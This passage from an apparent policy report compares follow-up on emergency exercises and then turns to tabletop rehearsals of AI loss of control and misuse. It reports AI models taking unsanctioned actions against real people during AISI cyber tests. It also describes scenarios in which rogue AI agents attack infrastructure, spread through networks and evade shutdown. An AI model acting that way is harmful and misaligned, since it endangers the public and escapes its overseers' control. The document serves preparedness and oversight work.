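Repeat tests are another difference between most of the successes and the failures, but they may partly be a result of success, since officials can't test a remedy until someone has built it. In 1980 and 1982, however, the exercises took place before the work was complete, and they gave the Pentagon evidence about what was still wrong.

Officials may have acted on some findings because the problems were easier to fix, but that does not explain every case. The Korean test was a small addition to an existing procedure, and eight hospital beds cost far less than preparing social care for a pandemic. Power plant exercises concern one type of accident in a small area, which authorities can rehearse every two years. But some findings that officials did not act on would have been easier to address. For example, writing a briefing paper about South Korea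 would have been simpler than opening four treatment centres. Officials also made some difficult changes, and reorganising American military transport was one of the hardest in any of these cases.

The other rival explanation, that a real shock made officials act, fits all four successes, so crediting the exercises alone probably overstates their effect. The power plant programme followed Three Mile Island, and the Korean task force followed MERS. Britain held its exercise during the Ebola epidemic, and the crises of 1979 helped change American policy within a year or so of Nifty Nugget. Alice, by contrast, concerned an outbreak in another country.

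A shock doesn't explain everything, however. Congress blocked the transport merger three years after the crises in Afghanistan and Iran. Korean officials noticed that they lacked a general coronavirus test only through an exercise, more than four years after MERS. FEMA still requires local authorities to correct faults decades after Three Mile Island because regulations now oblige it to.

The size of the outbreak may also have limited how much each country prepared afterwards. Britain had three Ebola cases and no onward spread, and it prepared for a few patients at a time. South Korea's government prepared laboratories that could expand, after MERS had spread through the country's hospitals.

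## Exercises for AI emergencies

Health officials in South Korea and Britain could base their exercises on earlier outbreaks, but planners of AI exercises have had far fewer real events to work from. Since 2024, governments and researchers have rehearsed two main kinds of AI emergency. One is misuse, in which criminals or a hostile state use an AI system to cause harm. The other is loss of control, in which the system takes harmful actions nobody told it to take and its operators struggle to stop it.

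Small-scale loss of control is no longer purely hypothetical. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests. The institute changed its testing procedures in response, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

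### What governments and researchers have rehearsed

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the first federal simulation of an AI attack on 13 June 2024. More than 50 experts from governments and companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, met for four hours in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). They worked on how companies and government would share information about a cyber incident involving an AI system. CISA did not disclose the scenario at the time but later posted it online.

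In 2025, RAND, an American research organisation, rehearsed a full loss of control over AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting that spring. Each run was a two-hour tabletop exercise in which participants played the senior officials who advise the President on national security. RAND began the work on its own initiative and paid for it from operating income and philanthropic gifts.

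In the first turn, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots and the controls of water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents, programs that pursue a goal on their own. Nobody controls the agents, which are spreading through networks worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

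Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs, from only one official in the third to all officials in the fourth. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RAND has also run a scenario about an AI-generated virus ten times, with 119 participants.

RAND's European branch, AISI and the Canadian research institute Mila ran three exercises, one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* that 15 to 20 senior officials took part in each, playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had publicly backed and funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second turn,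 a rival released an equally capable model that had few safeguards and open weights, so anyone could download and run it.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes the institute's simulation, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) ran an exercise for members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes how an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine played Beijing in a crisis over Taiwan, so the exercise rehearsed an attack by a state rather than a loss of control. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about governments and companies competing to develop AI, is mainly about long-term strategy.

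AI companies hold exercises too but reveal little about them. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through the political aftermath of a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

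According to Curi, this planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. A company could do that well and still be slow to contain the disaster. Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, argues that the executives are repeating a failed script from thirty years of debate about cybersecurity, in which people assume that catastrophe is inevitable and the news media treat the scenario as evidence of a threat. Lawson's argument is a good reason to distrust an exercise as a forecast, but it matters less for a finding such as a missing contact list, which someone can check however likely the scenario is.

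### What the participants lacked

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, participants wanted very different responses depending on who had attacked. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, but they found some measures that would help in either case, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

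Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. They doubted that the government could do this, since it would need to know which systems were in use and get help from the companies that made them, including foreign ones. One group pointed out that the AI agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks that officials needed to coordinate a response, a problem familiar to Cold War planners.

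The European officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed on a threshold beforehand. They could judge how dangerous the model was only from what its developer told them. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

The scenario writers built some of these difficulties into the exercises. RAND withheld the attacker's identity, so participants were bound to want it, and FlowGPT's government funding was part of the script. Participants can also be wrong about what the government can do, especially when most of them don't work for it. Their findings are best treated as questions for the departments concerned. An official could find out within weeks whether the United States has a list of the systems it would shut down first, and that answer would be better evidence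 than any participant's opinion.

### What became of the findings

CISA's exercises have the best-documented follow-up. SecurityWeek reported after the first exercise that the agency would use the lessons to write a playbook for AI security incidents, then test it in a second exercise. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* confirms that the second exercise tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. CISA published the playbook in January 2025.

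The playbook therefore had an owner and a test before publication, which is more than most of the Cygnus findings had. But because the test was another discussion, it could show only that participants understood the procedure, not that a company would share damaging information about its own model during a real incident.

CISA's position has also become less certain. In *As the White House touts its AI task force*, Geller (2026) reported in November that the agency was missing from public discussion of a new White House group on AI security, and that experts thought the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without it. Unlike the bodies responsible for GAO's biodefence recommendations, CISA still exists, and it still has some role in AI incidents, having helped write federal advice on them the month before. But if the task force takes charge of AI incidents, someone will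 have to decide whether CISA's playbook still applies.

Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks that participants in Robot Insurgency wanted, including backup systems for critical infrastructure, a way to counterattack a rogue agent, and a back channel to China. They suggest that the US government "or other actors" could pursue these. None of the 12 has an owner, a deadline or a budget. The actions from Exercise Alice had no owners either, but the health department that commissioned Alice had the power to assign them, and RAND did not.

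RAND's next step is to repeat the exercise, perhaps giving participants a capability they had asked for, such as rapid attribution of the attack. This could show whether the capability is worth building, but not whether it would work in practice, because the exercise would simply assume that it works.

The table records what is public about follow-up. A dash means unknown.

| Exercise | Owner of the remedy | Deadline | Money | Later test |
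|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | CISA, for the playbook | – | – | Second tabletop, using a draft |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency, 2025 | None | None | None | Further runs planned |
| Germany, the Netherlands and France, published 2026 | None in the published summary | None in the published summary | – | – |
| OpenAI's internal exercises | – | – | – | – |

For the research exercises, the table shows that follow-up depends on whether an official who attended the exercise or read the report chose to take a finding back to a department. The table is not evidence of neglect, because the exercises in it are recent and some of the remedies would take years.

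### Who has to hold an exercise

In the United States, the federal rules for AI companies are mostly voluntary. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing on an order that President Trump signed in June, describes a voluntary framework for companies as the order's central element. But the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gives named government officials 30 or 60 days for particular tasks, such as finding grant money for people developing AI tools that detect software vulnerabilities. The report on Crimson Contagion had no such deadlines. A president who wanted departments to act on the findings of an AI exercise could evidently assign the work to named officials with deadlines too.

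In October 2026 NIST, working with CISA and the National Security Agency, issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach their operator's controls. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) covers preparing staff to respond, shutting down unwanted activity and notifying the government. Under the guidance, companies should also verify that containment works before they restart an agent, which is close to validation as NATO defines it.

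According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which the companies it covers must assess and mitigate. California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. These duties are useful, but a company can assess a risk or report an incident without ever having practised its response.

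Companies can also bind themselves. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2023 provided for "safety drills", and OpenAI confirmed to Axios in 2026 that it still holds exercises of some kind. But a company can rewrite its own framework, and OpenAI's statement doesn't cover how often it holds them, what it has found or who has to correct the faults.

The British government has recognised the danger of losing control of AI but has not publicly assigned responsibility for responding to it. In February 2026, an MP or peer asked how the government coordinated preparations for loss of control across departments. In reply, Narayan (2026), a junior technology minister, described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for work on making AI systems behave as intended, but named no plan, lead official or exercise (*Artificial Intelligence*). In a separate answer, also titled *Artificial Intelligence*,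 Jarvis (2026) said that the technology department's AI risk register includes loss of control. The National Risk Register, which informs emergency planning, refers to AI only as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency.

Departments may have plans that ministers did not mention. Narayan also wrote that the government would legislate "on the basis of evidence where any serious gaps exist". An exercise is one of the few ways to find such gaps before an emergency. If Britain rehearsed an AI emergency in one of its planned annual national exercises, the government's promise to publish findings would apply to that exercise.

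### Two kinds of owner and two kinds of secret

An AI emergency divides responsibility more awkwardly than most of the earlier cases. In Britain, the health department and hospitals that respond to a pandemic at least belong to the same public system. In Robot Insurgency, participants noted that most people with the skills to analyse a rogue agent work for AI companies, and that the government would need information from whoever owned the affected networks. An AI company would have to repair its own model because the government couldn't, but it would have no authority to order a power station to disconnect.

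Recommendations can easily go unimplemented when governments and AI developers share responsibility for them. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urged "governments and developers" to improve safety governance by fostering strong safety cultures. Each group could reasonably agree and wait for the other to act, as British organisations could when a lesson from Exercise Cygnus was assigned to "all organisations".

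Secrecy could make this worse. A company may keep its exercise results commercially confidential, while a government classifies its own for security reasons. Suppose a company discovers in a private exercise that its staff don't know which agency to call at night, and that agency discovers in a classified exercise that it has no number for the company. Together they could easily fix the problem, but neither knows what the other found. The European exercises suggest that the problem is real, since officials there depended on what the developer chose to reveal. Shamir and colleagues report that participants saw public funding and government purchasing as ways to get more information from developers.

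As in the earlier cases, publishing a finding may achieve little on its own. Sharing it with the one organisation able to fix the problem would probably matter more. CISA's exercises had companies and agencies in the same room, so the findings that came up there reached the organisations able to act on them.

### Faster repairs that wear out sooner

Some AI weaknesses should be much easier to fix than those in the Cygnus report. When a fault is in one company's model, that company owns the software, employs the people who understand it and can often change it without anyone else's permission. The US bomber force and the South Korean laboratory were in a similar position when the first set up its airborne command post and the second added a coronavirus test.

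There is some evidence that companies do make such repairs. In its answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government said that AISI's testing had found many vulnerabilities in models, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic addressed before release. This is the government's own account, and a company might address a vulnerability without removing it completely. The findings also came from technical tests rather than exercises. Conditions favoured repair, since each fault had an obvious owner, the planned release served as a deadline, and the testers could test again. AISI also changed its own procedures after the August incident, another repair that one organisation could make alone.

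A company can fix a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't fix or recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In the second turn of the European exercises, the government lost its influence over the developer for much the same reason.

A single company's repair may not be enough in a large emergency either. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) rated 13 government capabilities against a range of scenarios. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 had no substitute, so losing any one of them could make the whole response fail. If each of those 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, all of them would work only 28% of the time. Mengesha and colleagues treat their results as tentative because the research team assigned the ratings itself and rated each capability at most twice.

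AI models may change before anyone acts on an exercise's findings, a problem that nuclear and pandemic planners hardly faced. Most of the Cygnus lessons had still not been fully implemented after 44 months. A company that replaced its main model every six months would do so seven times in that period. Some findings would become irrelevant, and a safeguard that passed its test on one model might fail on the next. The company would therefore need to recheck lessons about a particular model with each replacement.

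Findings about people and institutions last longer. Most of the 12 items that RAND's participants wanted, including secure communications, public messaging and a channel to China, would be as useful with next year's models as with this year's. They are also slow to put in place, so a government that waits to see what the next model can do may never start on them.

Repeat exercises can take little time when they are as short as RAND's and require no preparation from participants. But a two-hour discussion can't show that a shutdown works. A company could test that without any other organisation's consent by timing how long its staff take to cut off a test agent's access, correcting the delays and repeating the drill with its next model.

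### Which remedies have a record

The strongest precedent for compulsory correction is the American nuclear power programme, although its national success rate is unknown. It is relevant to AI mainly because a plant's operator has a financial reason to help local authorities prepare. An AI company might have a similar reason to help the government prepare if it could not release a model until both had passed a joint exercise. No country is known to have tried this. The programme's 120-day deadline might be too long for a model that its developer will soon replace. A public authority could also block the arrangement by refusing to take part, as happened at Shoreham.

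The US Army's work on friendly fire and the exercises that followed Nifty Nugget also provide some support for repeating the same kind of test. For AI, RAND's planned reruns are a start, but someone would have to build a capability before an exercise could test it.

Mengesha and colleagues propose capability-based planning, in which a government works out what it must be able to do across many possible emergencies instead of preparing for the most likely one. For each type of threat, they sort scenarios by three either-or questions, such as whether the harm was intended, which gives eight combinations. They then ask whether each capability applies, whether the government could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it.

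This method would avoid one of Britain's mistakes, concentrating on influenza. It has a long history in American defence and homeland security, and Britain assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026. But wide use doesn't show that the method gets weaknesses fixed. FEMA had a national list of target capabilities well before Covid-19, yet HHS found in 2019 that the country could not make enough protective equipment. For AI, the method has only been piloted, on 13 of the 65 capabilities on the team's list.

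Companies could also supply better scenarios. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering to work out how an AI system's controls could fail, and suggests that companies share the resulting scenarios with governments for tabletop exercises. Officials would then rehearse failures that engineers consider plausible. Nobody appears to have tested whether companies would share their most embarrassing scenarios. Even if exercises became more realistic, someone would still have to act on the findings.

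A compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI is less proven. It has support from both parties in Congress and some AI companies, according to Curi, although experts have questioned whether turning off all AI systems is feasible. Some of RAND's participants thought switches for robots and vehicles would have to be physical parts of the machines, because an attacker might control the software. Others raised concerns about security and civil rights. A government could try such a switch on a few machines long before requiring one in all of them.

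The cheapest measure would be for companies and agencies at a joint exercise to agree, before leaving, who will correct each fault, by when, and how they will test the correction. This needs no new technology or law. A few health exercises have done something similar, but it is not known whether this led to more corrections. CISA or AISI could find out by doing this at some exercises and not others, then comparing how many faults remained a year later.
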